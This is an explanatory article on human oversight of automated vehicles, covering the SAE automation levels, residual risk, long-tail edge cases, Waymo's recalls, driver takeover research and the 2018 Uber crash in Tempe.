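# Human oversight of automated vehicles and the question of how safe is safe enough

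## What do "in the loop", "on the loop" and "safe enough" mean for a vehicle?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which hardware and software do some or all of the driving. The term covers a family car that holds its lane and speed on a motorway while the owner watches. It also covers a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat, a service that the American company Waymo first offered in 2020, in a limited area. The owner has to correct the car's mistakes, and staff in a remote centre help the taxi when it gets stuck. Regulators and safety engineers therefore have to settle what the person must do and how much danger may remain once person and machine have both done their part. The terms they use come from car engineering, aviation, psychology and weapons policy, and some change meaning from one field to the next.

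### The driving task and its limits

Most of the engineering terms come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard better known as J3016. SAE, an association of engineers, wrote it with the International Organization for Standardization. The central term is the dynamic driving task, which is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what happens on it. The task includes planning an overtaking manoeuvre and sounding the horn but not choosing the destination, so a dispatcher who sends a taxi across town is not driving it.

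A system that performs this whole task without a supervising driver is an automated driving system (ADS). Its makers design it for certain roads, weather, speeds and places, which together form its operational design domain (ODD). One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour. Some domains have less exact limits. Another SAE example is a motorway system that needs visible lane markings but can use its map and the position of the car ahead to get past a short stretch of worn paint. If the markings stay hidden for longer, it alerts the person in the driver's seat to take over.

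When a trip cannot or should not continue, because a part has failed or the vehicle is about to leave its domain, the vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. It may pull onto the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on, or it may stop in its lane. "Minimal" is relative to the circumstances, and a car stopped in a live lane is still in some danger. J3016 has a separate term, failure mitigation strategy, for a cruder stop in the vehicle's path, which is the last resort when a power failure has disabled the ADS altogether or the person who should have taken over has not done so.

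### The six levels

J3016 sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, according to who does each part of the driving task and who must act when the system reaches its limit. The newest edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), came out in September and has plainer labels. Level 2, formerly labelled "partial driving automation", is now described as driver support for steering and speed "with continual driver supervision necessary".

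| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Who acts at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained; it may warn or brake in an emergency | Drives | The driver |
| 1 | Steering or speed | Does the rest and supervises | The driver, at once |
| 2 | Steering and speed | Watches the road, responds and supervises | The driver, at once |
| 3 | The whole task, inside its ODD | Stays ready to take over | The person, after an alert or an obvious breakdown |
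| 4 | The whole task, inside its ODD | Nothing; any occupant is a passenger | The system, which stops the vehicle safely by itself |
| 5 | The whole task, wherever a typically skilled person could drive | Nothing; any occupant is a passenger | The system |

Unlike a Level 2 user, a Level 3 user doesn't have to keep watch but must still be receptive. SAE International explains the difference with a fire alarm, which a person can notice ringing without having watched it. A Level 3 user should notice a burst tyre, because the car pulls hard to one side, but isn't expected to notice that the glass has dropped out of a door mirror. After issuing an alert, a Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds so that the user can get ready.

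At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over, so the passenger may sleep. The system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself whenever it needs to. Some Level 3 systems can also stop by themselves where there is a clear hard shoulder, but they are still Level 3 because they can do this only in some places.

J3016 explicitly states that its level numbers are not a ranking. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car that can handle open roads, other traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. Levels also apply to features rather than whole cars, so one car may have Level 2 support on the motorway and a Level 4 system that parks it.

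No set of tests can establish a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns it based on what it designed the feature to do. A buyer can therefore learn from the level what the manufacturer expects of the person, but very little about how well either the person or the system will perform.

### Where "the loop" comes from

In engineering, a control loop is a cycle in which a controller senses the state of a system, acts on it, and senses the result. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, found one of the earliest uses of "out of the loop" in a 1972 American patent for automated aircraft control. Its inventor, Willard Meilander of Goodyear Aerospace, described leaving the human controller out of the loop while a computer directed the planes. Research in the following years found that pilots outside the manual control loop were slower to detect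 changes in how the controls behaved and recovered less well than pilots who had stayed in it.

Merat and colleagues, a working group of researchers and car makers from Europe, North America and Japan, found early on that they disagreed about what the loop was. They settled on two criteria: whether the driver physically controls the vehicle, and whether the driver is monitoring the situation, which includes understanding how it is likely to develop. A driver who does both is in the loop. One who monitors while the system steers is on the loop. A driver who is not monitoring, such as someone daydreaming in an ordinary car, is out of the loop even with both hands on the wheel. Merat and colleagues treat the three as regions on a continuum, since a system can steer and still pass forces back through the wheel to the driver's hands.

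Weapons policy uses the same phrases, but there the question is whether a machine needs a person's command before it uses force. Human Rights Watch defines a human-on-the-loop weapon as a robot that selects targets and delivers force while a human operator can override it. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (2013) match this to the "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" of American military policy. Human Rights Watch also classes some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because it considers the supervision too limited to count, and the same doubt applies to human supervision of cars.

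For vehicles, the more practical usage is close to the one in weapons policy, because an observer can check whether a vehicle waits for a person but cannot easily check what a driver has understood. Here, a human in the loop is a person whose input the vehicle needs before it takes or continues an action. A human on the loop watches the vehicle act by itself and can step in. A person who does neither is out of the loop.

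### Five people and where they stand

Two of the people in the table below work remotely. Remote assistance means giving information, advice or permission to a vehicle that keeps driving itself, such as confirming through its cameras that the object in the lane is an empty bag. Remote driving means steering, braking or accelerating a vehicle in real time from elsewhere. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, distinguish the two by where the vehicle's software uses the person's input. The person is assisting if the input only helps the software interpret the scene or plan a path, and driving if it goes straight to the controls.

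| Person | Does the vehicle wait for them? | Do they watch continuously? | What can they do? | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 driver | No, though some cars stop if the driver shows no sign of attention | Yes | Steer, brake, accelerate or switch the system off at any moment | On the loop |
| Safety driver in a test vehicle | No | Yes | Take over at any moment | On the loop |
| Level 3 fallback user | No; after an alert the system drives on for at least several seconds | No, but they must be awake and able to respond | Take over and drive on, or bring the vehicle to a stop | Out of the loop until the alert |
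| Remote assistant | Yes, at the point where it cannot go on alone | Not as a rule | Inform, advise or permit, but not steer or brake | In the loop for that one decision |
| Remote driver | Yes; it moves on their commands | Yes | Steer, brake and accelerate from a distance | In the loop |

The table describes each job as its designers intend it. Real cases fit less neatly, and the Level 2 driver fits worst. This person is driving in law and in J3016, but with a hands-free system on a motorway they sit and watch. A driver who stops watching still has the role of driver, because J3016 defines roles by how the system is meant to be used rather than by what people do. Under Merat and colleagues' definitions, however, that driver is out of the loop.

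This case is also becoming more common. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), United Nations rules for driver assistance now allow hands-free motorway driving and lane changes that the system starts, provided that the car constantly monitors the driver. BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from this year's revised 7 Series, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class. Their Level 3 systems were expensive, worked only in narrow conditions and found few buyers, and the manufacturer is liable while such a system is active. Both firms are focusing on what the industry calls "Level 2+". J3016 has no such level, and the driver of a Level 2+ car has the same duties as any other Level 2 driver.

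The safety driver does almost the same work as the Level 2 driver, but often in a vehicle of a different level. A company testing a Level 4 system puts a trained person in the seat to watch the road and intervene. The system is still Level 4 because the company designed it to be, so one cannot tell from the level number alone whether anybody is watching.

The problem at Level 3 is that a user who has fallen asleep is still formally the fallback-ready user, and the system still depends on a response that may not come.

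A remote person's role can change a system's automation level. If a driverless vehicle sometimes relies on a remote person to take over the driving when it fails or leaves its ODD, SAE International classifies the system as Level 3, even though the vehicle is empty. If the vehicle first parks itself at the roadside and a remote driver then brings it back to the depot, the system is Level 4. A remote assistant's role can change too. Shi and colleagues argue that an assistant who guides a vehicle outside its ODD must watch it continuously, because the vehicle can no longer reliably avoid collisions there.

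### Hazard, risk and what remains

Explaining "safe enough" requires a few terms. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a parked van that hides a child at the kerb. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Remaining risk, which engineers also call residual risk, is what is left after all precautions have taken effect.

Some invented figures show how the three differ. Suppose that a shuttle passes such a van 10,000 times a year, and that at normal speed one pass in 10,000 would seriously injure a child, or one child a year. If slowing down cuts the chance to one in a million, the hazard is the same, because the van is still there, but the remaining risk falls to one serious injury in 100 years of service. A fleet of 1,000 such shuttles would still seriously injure ten children a year. Whether the remaining risk seems tiny or intolerable depends a good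 deal on whether people count by the vehicle or by the fleet.

A human overseer is one of the precautions in such a calculation, and reduces the remaining risk only to the extent that they notice and act in time.

Absolute safety is the goal that a vehicle never plays any part in harm. An acceptable safety threshold is a stated level of remaining risk at or below which a company may deploy the vehicle, knowing that some harm will still occur.

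People disagree about where the threshold should lie and whether human drivers are the right comparison. It also matters where and when the vehicle drives. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and many people called for strict general standards. A month after the death, the Scientific American opinion piece *To Make Autonomous Vehicles Safe, We Have to Rethink "Autonomous" and "Safe"* argued against a single standard for all vehicles, partly because no test could cover every situation. Its example was a vehicle with an excellent record in most conditions that might still be dangerous in rain at night. A figure for remaining risk is therefore of little use without the ODD it applies to.

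## Why can automated vehicles not yet handle every situation alone?

Most situations on the road occur often, and engineers have years of recordings of them to train a system on. The rest form the "long tail", the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common, such as a sofa in the fast lane or a police officer waving cars through a red light. Engineers also call these "edge cases" or "corner cases".

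### Rare one by one, common together

Suppose a system cannot handle 1,000 kinds of surprise, and a vehicle meets each kind once every 100 million miles on average. It then meets a surprise of some kind every 100,000 miles on average. Fixing one kind removes only 0.1% of the surprises and raises the average distance between them to about 100,100 miles.

If a surprise comes up once every 100,000 miles, a person who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet one in a decade, while a fleet that drives two million miles a week would meet 20 every week. Waymo's fleet was covering about that distance each week in late 2025, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

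Such a fleet would drive 100 million miles in 50 weeks and in that time meet about 63% of the 1,000 kinds of surprise at least once. If engineers fixed each kind when it first appeared, and every fix worked, the average distance between surprises would rise to about 270,000 miles. After ten years, almost no kinds would be left to fix.

Testing helps much less when unsafe surprises come in many rare kinds. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a talk by an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, compares two imaginary cases in which a vehicle meets one unsafe surprise per million miles. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. Engineers would see each kind about ten times in a billion miles of testing and, with luck, fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every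 100 billion miles. Engineers would see only 1% of them in the same billion miles, and fixing all of those would increase the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

The two vehicles have the same safety record before engineers start making fixes, so the engineers cannot tell from the record which case they are in. Koopman was not certain either, and put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on the slide about the real world.

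Rarity also makes learning harder, as Liu and Feng (2022) explain in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. A neural network learns through many small corrections, each averaged over a batch of examples. Nearly all examples of ordinary driving contain no information about how to avoid a crash. If one example in a million does, the average is extremely noisy. Under a simplifying assumption, its variance is at least a million times that of an average over the useful examples alone. Training only on the useful examples would help, but developers would first have to find them. Crashes alone are not enough, because the system also has to learn from near misses in which it did the right thing.

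*Driving the long tail*, by Mobileye, a company that makes driving systems, proposes addressing this by having software search for whole classes of scenario in which the system fails, then concentrating the training on those. That works to the extent that rare failures share causes. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post, argues instead that each rare problem is different in kind and that fixing one doesn't fix the others. If rare failures do share causes, so that the fix for a child hidden behind a van also works for a hidden cyclist or dog, 1,000 kinds of surprise may need only 50 fixes.

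Engineers can simulate rare events as often as they like. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 110 studies. Of these, 87 tried to find or generate rare cases, mostly because road testing is expensive, risky and unlikely to produce them. Making simulations realistic is a recurring difficulty. Koopman also objects that simulation only tests situations somebody has thought of.

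The arithmetic above is too simple in several ways. Some real surprises are more common than others, and engineers meet those first, so progress is quick at the start and slow later. Surprises also differ in how dangerous they are, and they may occur together. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) points out that weather or a public event can set off the same fault in many vehicles before anyone has time to fix it. In December 2025, for example, a power cut in San Francisco stopped Waymo cars in the street. Finally, a fix may not work, and an update may introduce a new fault.

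### What goes wrong at the limits

Some failures begin with perception. Koopman's team tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. People in yellow raincoats are not rare, so Koopman defines an edge case in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the street.

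A system that detects every person correctly must still predict what they will do. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off hours. Waymo reported minor injuries. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough for the place and time of day. No driver can predict where a particular child will go, but careful drivers slow down outside schools because a child may run into the road.

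Directions from people are harder still for automated vehicles to handle, because a police officer or a flagger (a road worker who directs traffic) can overrule the signs and signals. In Koopman's example, a person has a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground and the person is a pedestrian resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross and drive on. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign to "slow".

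Researchers have made some progress on automatically recognising traffic controllers' gestures. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) cites a neural network that recognised them almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds. But this was under controlled conditions with a limited set of standard gestures, and it is unclear how well the network would cope with smoke, bad weather or a half-hidden officer. Some commercial robotaxis now respond to traffic police, according to an independent review by the testing company TÜV Süd that the paper also cites.

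Roads also change, and Waymo had to suspend part of its service in 2026 as a result. According to the company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in six events in Phoenix in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

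Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began installing new software on June 16 and resuming freeway service on June 25. The update improves recognition of construction zones, ranks them above other hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also gave its remote assistants more ways to help a car that has entered one. The April measures had not prevented the May events, which happened elsewhere and in a somewhat different way.

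Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) noted that this was Waymo's second recall in just over a month. The earlier one concerned floods and illustrates a failure to act on the limits of the ODD. On April 20, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and slowed down, but drove on.

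Waymo responded the same day by limiting the conditions in which its cars may operate, using weather controls and changes to its maps. It was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May. The interim measure keeps cars away from places that may flood, so safety depends less on a car making the right decision when it reaches water.

In that case the car had at least detected the problem. Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar conditions. In his example, a system that has learned about dry and wet roads may treat a damp road as entirely dry. If the system detects nothing unusual, nothing prompts it to stop or ask a person for help.

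### When stopping is the hazard

A system that detects it has reached its limit will normally stop the vehicle to reach a minimal risk condition. Tandon and colleagues examined cases where the stop itself causes problems, compiling a table of 11 entries dated from 2022 to 2026 from news reports, a California legislative hearing and City of San Francisco documents.

In the most serious recent case, a robotaxi stopped in the road near the scene of a fatal mass shooting in Austin, Texas, and blocked an emergency medical vehicle on its way there. In 2023, around ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not move. In another Austin case, several cars pulled over because of severe weather, as their makers intended, but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.

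Tandon and colleagues labelled each entry according to the part of the system that seemed to be at fault:

| Part of the system | Its job | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Recognising what is there | 5 | Cars drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires |
| Planning | Choosing where to go and where to stop | 6 | Cars sheltering from a storm partly blocked a ramp |
| Control | Carrying out the movement | 7 | A car that police had pulled over moved forward again |

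The numbers add up to more than 11 because seven entries have two labels. The researchers based the labels on their reading of public accounts, and another team might have assigned some differently.

Seven of the 11 entries describe a machine that stopped suddenly or stood in the way, including a food-delivery robot that blocked a fire engine. In the other four, the vehicle moved when it should have stayed still. One of these was a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had just hit. The table therefore shows two opposite mistakes, and a rule that made cars less likely to stop could reduce the first while increasing the second.

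It cannot show how often either happens. Five of the entries come from a single hearing, and some describe one event while others describe a pattern, such as repeated unplanned stops on San Francisco's bus and tram routes. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and that no central system collects such reports. They want vehicles to take instructions from people at the scene, including spoken ones, but the language models that might make this possible have mostly been tried in simulation or other constrained settings.

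### Waymo and the school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, according to the company's statement in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

In 2025 some Waymo cars began driving past stopped school buses. Atlanta's school system reported six cases between May and November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Austin's school district had documented 19 by late November. In one of them, NPR reported, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road.

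Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. These features had not caused this fault until a release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes classed a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and moved the car out of the way, past the stop arm.

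Between November 5 and 17, Waymo installed a software fix that gives staying stopped for a school bus priority over getting out of the way. On December 10 it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo linked the fault to 12 police citations and no collisions.

This explanation is probably incomplete. Atlanta's count starts in May, four months before most of the fleet had the faulty release. Waymo's vehicles also kept passing stopped school buses after the fix. Austin recorded its 20th citation on December 1, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), and Education Week (2026) put the district's total at 23 in January. In at least one of the later cases, a remote assistant's wrong answer was also a cause, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated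 Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo refused.

On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. News stories about the query still give the earlier totals of 19 incidents in Austin and six in Atlanta. Most of those happened before the fix was complete, so the agency is presumably counting many others.

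Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. That period includes the summer holiday, but also the first months of a new school year. This is reasonable evidence that later changes worked where the November fix did not. However, a citation depends on somebody recording the car and reporting it to the police, so some passings may have gone uncited.

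Waymo also says it does better around school buses than human drivers, who by its account used to commit more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. But human drivers cover far more miles there, so the totals alone don't show who does better.

Koopman takes the episode as a sign that retraining does not always fix a known fault. He cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo train its cars to stop for buses. He speculates that the cause may be end-to-end learning, in which one learned model covers everything from the sensors to the driving decisions. If such a model learns a wrong behavior, engineers may struggle to work out which training data would correct it.

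### Is the tail shrinking?

The spread of driverless service is the best argument that automated vehicles face fewer situations they can't handle alone. In February 2025, Shimanuki and colleagues described Waymo as a small operation in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. CBS News reported that by December Waymo also served Austin and Atlanta, gave hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week and planned to expand to about two dozen more cities.

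Waymo's fleet has also grown. NHTSA put the number of vehicles at about 2,000 in October 2025, when it opened its first school-bus investigation with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* says the 2,895 vehicles in the November 2026 query are nearly three quarters of those Waymo owns, which implies a total of roughly 4,000. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) links to reports that the company plans to have 20,000.

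A company could hardly run thousands of cars with nobody in the driver's seat if they met dangerous surprises every few hundred miles. Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. It can also correct a fault in every car within weeks, as it did after the construction-zone events. The number of incidents can rise while the rate per mile falls, because the fleet is driving many more miles.

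Koopman is more doubtful. More cars in more cities means more exposure to unfamiliar situations, and he thinks it will easily take another decade before training covers enough of them, if it ever does. He also notes that robotaxis already depend on remote staff when they cannot resolve a situation. Their spread is therefore better evidence of what cars can do with human help than of what they could do alone.

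Fleet growth would also speed up learning, but how much depends on the shape of the tail. With the 1,000 kinds of surprise in the first example, a fleet that drove ten million miles a week would encounter 100 surprises a week instead of 20, but it would encounter each kind every ten weeks instead of every 50. In Koopman's case of 100,000 much rarer kinds, the same fleet would take almost two centuries, on average, to encounter any particular one.

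## Can a person in the driver's seat supervise the system reliably?

Keeping a person in the driver's seat is the simplest way to cover the situations a system cannot handle. The owner of a Level 2 car supervises the system on every trip, and a safety driver in a test vehicle does so as a paid job. Both arrangements assume that someone who is not driving will notice a mistake and correct it within seconds.

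### Why watching is harder than driving

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts that the designers could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hard ones. The operator also gets less practice, so their skill declines as the remaining work gets harder. They must also monitor a machine that seldom needs intervention, and Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

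Psychologists call this decline a loss of vigilance, and it can affect a driver whose eyes never leave the road. Automation also weakens situation awareness, the driver's understanding of what is around the car, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A person who is steering has to keep this knowledge up to date, for instance by checking the mirror before changing lanes. If the car changes lanes by itself, the driver may not know there is a motorcycle beside them when they suddenly have to swerve.

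People can become worse at supervising an automated system as it becomes more reliable. After a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reviewed the research and reported that people are worse at detecting the failures of a system that rarely fails (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

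Improving the system can make the car more dangerous if the driver pays less attention as a result. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver misses one mistake in 1,000, so an uncorrected mistake occurs every million miles. An update makes mistakes ten times rarer, but the driver relaxes and now misses one in 50. An uncorrected mistake then occurs every 500,000 miles, twice as often as before. If engineers eventually get the system down to one mistake every million miles, the car will be as safe as it was at the start even if the driver is asleep. The danger is greatest between these stages, when the driver trusts the system enough to relax but still needs to catch its mistakes.

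### From the alert to the brake

In a Level 3 car, a takeover starts with an alert. The driver has to notice it, stop what they are doing and look up. They put their hands on the wheel and a foot near the pedals, work out what is wrong and what the surrounding traffic is doing, and then brake or steer. These steps overlap, and drivers can have their hands on the wheel well before they understand the situation. Researchers usually measure takeover time up to the moment the driver takes control, so a short time may only mean that the driver grabbed the wheel quickly. At Level 2 there may be no alert, because the system has not detected the problem.

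The historical baseline for takeover times is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis that compares mean times from 129 studies of automation at Level 2 or higher. Zhang and colleagues found that people took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the alert used sound or vibration. They took longer when they were holding a device or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect.

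Mean takeover times, which measure how long drivers take to resume control from the automated system, average 2.72 seconds across studies and range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, according to the review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025). Times in real cars can differ substantially from times in simulators, where much of this research takes place, according to the same review.

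Average takeover time is also the wrong figure for judging safety, because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020), two of the meta-analysts, make this point in their talk *Transition from automated to manual driving* and add that their work measured how fast people took over, not how well. Times can vary widely between drivers. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, cite an earlier experiment in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing was urgent.

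At 30 metres per second (108 km/h, or 67 mph), a car travels 90 metres during a 3-second takeover and 300 metres during a 10-second one. If the driver then brakes firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, the car travels about another 64 metres before stopping.

Suppose a lorry has stopped 150 metres ahead and the car keeps its speed until the driver acts. A driver who brakes after 2 seconds stops with about 26 metres to spare. One who brakes after 3 seconds hits the lorry at about 28 km/h, and one who brakes after 4 seconds hits it at about 79 km/h. A driver who needs 10 seconds hits it without braking, because the car reaches the lorry after 5. A Level 3 system should brake for a lorry it has recognised, so the example applies mainly to hazards the system has missed or misjudged.

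### Taking over in time and still crashing

A simulator experiment tested a situation similar to this example. In *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles* (Karimi, Barbin and colleagues, 2025), 30 Norwegian drivers aged 23 to 38 sat in a simulated Level 3 car travelling at 110 km/h, with their hands and feet off the controls. They were split into three groups of ten, each with a different way of taking over. On the last run, two crashed vehicles blocked the lane round a bend, and the car gave 5 seconds' warning.

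| Way of taking over | Mean time in the emergency | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Pedals | 1.04 seconds | 0 of 10 |
| Steering wheel | 2.00 seconds | 1 of 10 |
| Button | 2.49 seconds | 3 of 10 |

All but one of the 30 drivers took over within the 5 seconds, yet four crashed, so at least three crashed despite taking over in time. The pedals probably did best partly because pressing the brake also slows the car, whereas a driver who presses a button still has to brake or steer. With ten people in each group, the crash counts are only suggestive. The drivers had practised beforehand and had no phone or film to distract them, which probably made them quicker than many real users would be.

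*Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examines what drivers decide. The researchers first asked 315 people in China to rate how much they would gain or lose from various outcomes when choosing a route, overtaking or avoiding a collision. They then weighted the ratings by how often the system's advice was right. Suppose a driver rates successful overtaking at +5, bad overtaking at −10 and not overtaking at 0. If the advice to overtake is right 80% of the time, following it is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = +2, so the driver should overtake. If it is right only 60% of the time, following it is worth −1, so the driver should not overtake.

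In two simulator experiments with 54 people each, drivers who had more than about 3.5 seconds came close to the best choice by this measure. With less time, they fell back on simple cautious rules, such as always avoiding the collision whatever the system advised. A driver with only 2 seconds is evidently not weighing the system's advice. Always avoiding the collision is often sensible, though, so a low score does not necessarily mean a dangerous decision.

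The best evidence from real roads is Wang and Zhou's collection of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 models of car with Level 2 systems. The researchers studied the 6,206 that happened while the car was following its lane or another vehicle, leaving out those in which the driver simply wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. In 65.6% of the takeovers where the driver braked or steered, they had started to do so before the system switched off, so most of these drivers were not waiting for the car to alert them.

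Wang and Zhou then examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. They measured time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. For example, a gap of 30 metres that shrinks by 10 metres per second gives 3 seconds. In 78.5% of cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the 5 seconds after the system switched off than in the 5 seconds before. Where the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

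The danger tends to peak after the person has formally taken charge, partly because a car that is closing in keeps doing so until the brakes take effect. The data can't show how often drivers fail to take over when they should, because every clip in the collection contains a takeover. Some recordings also came from volunteers who use openpilot, an add-on driver-assistance system, and who may be keener and more attentive than most owners.

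### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental system, which was designed to do all the driving on a mapped route. A safety driver sat at the wheel. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | System | Operator |
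|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classed her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other"; predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Classed her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classed her as an unknown object partly in the lane; planned to steer round her | Looking down |
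| 1.2 | Classed her as a bicycle in the car's path; held back from braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switched off when the operator steered | Turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors had therefore detected Herzberg early enough, but the software did not correctly predict her path. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not track her steady movement across the road. It also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

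Uber deliberately included the one-second delay to prevent violent braking for false alarms. In an emergency, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, so the design relied most on the operator when the least time was left. The software did not alert the operator when the wait began. If the car could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limit of 7 metres per second squared, it would not brake hard merely to soften the impact.

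Whenever Uber's system was driving, it also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

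The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been attending to the system's tablet, but its records contain no interaction before the crash. She had driven the loop 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start braking and prevent the crash.

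Uber had created the conditions for this. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the crew from two people to one in autumn 2017, while other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. When they did check between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. It had no safety division or formal safety plan.

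The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber.

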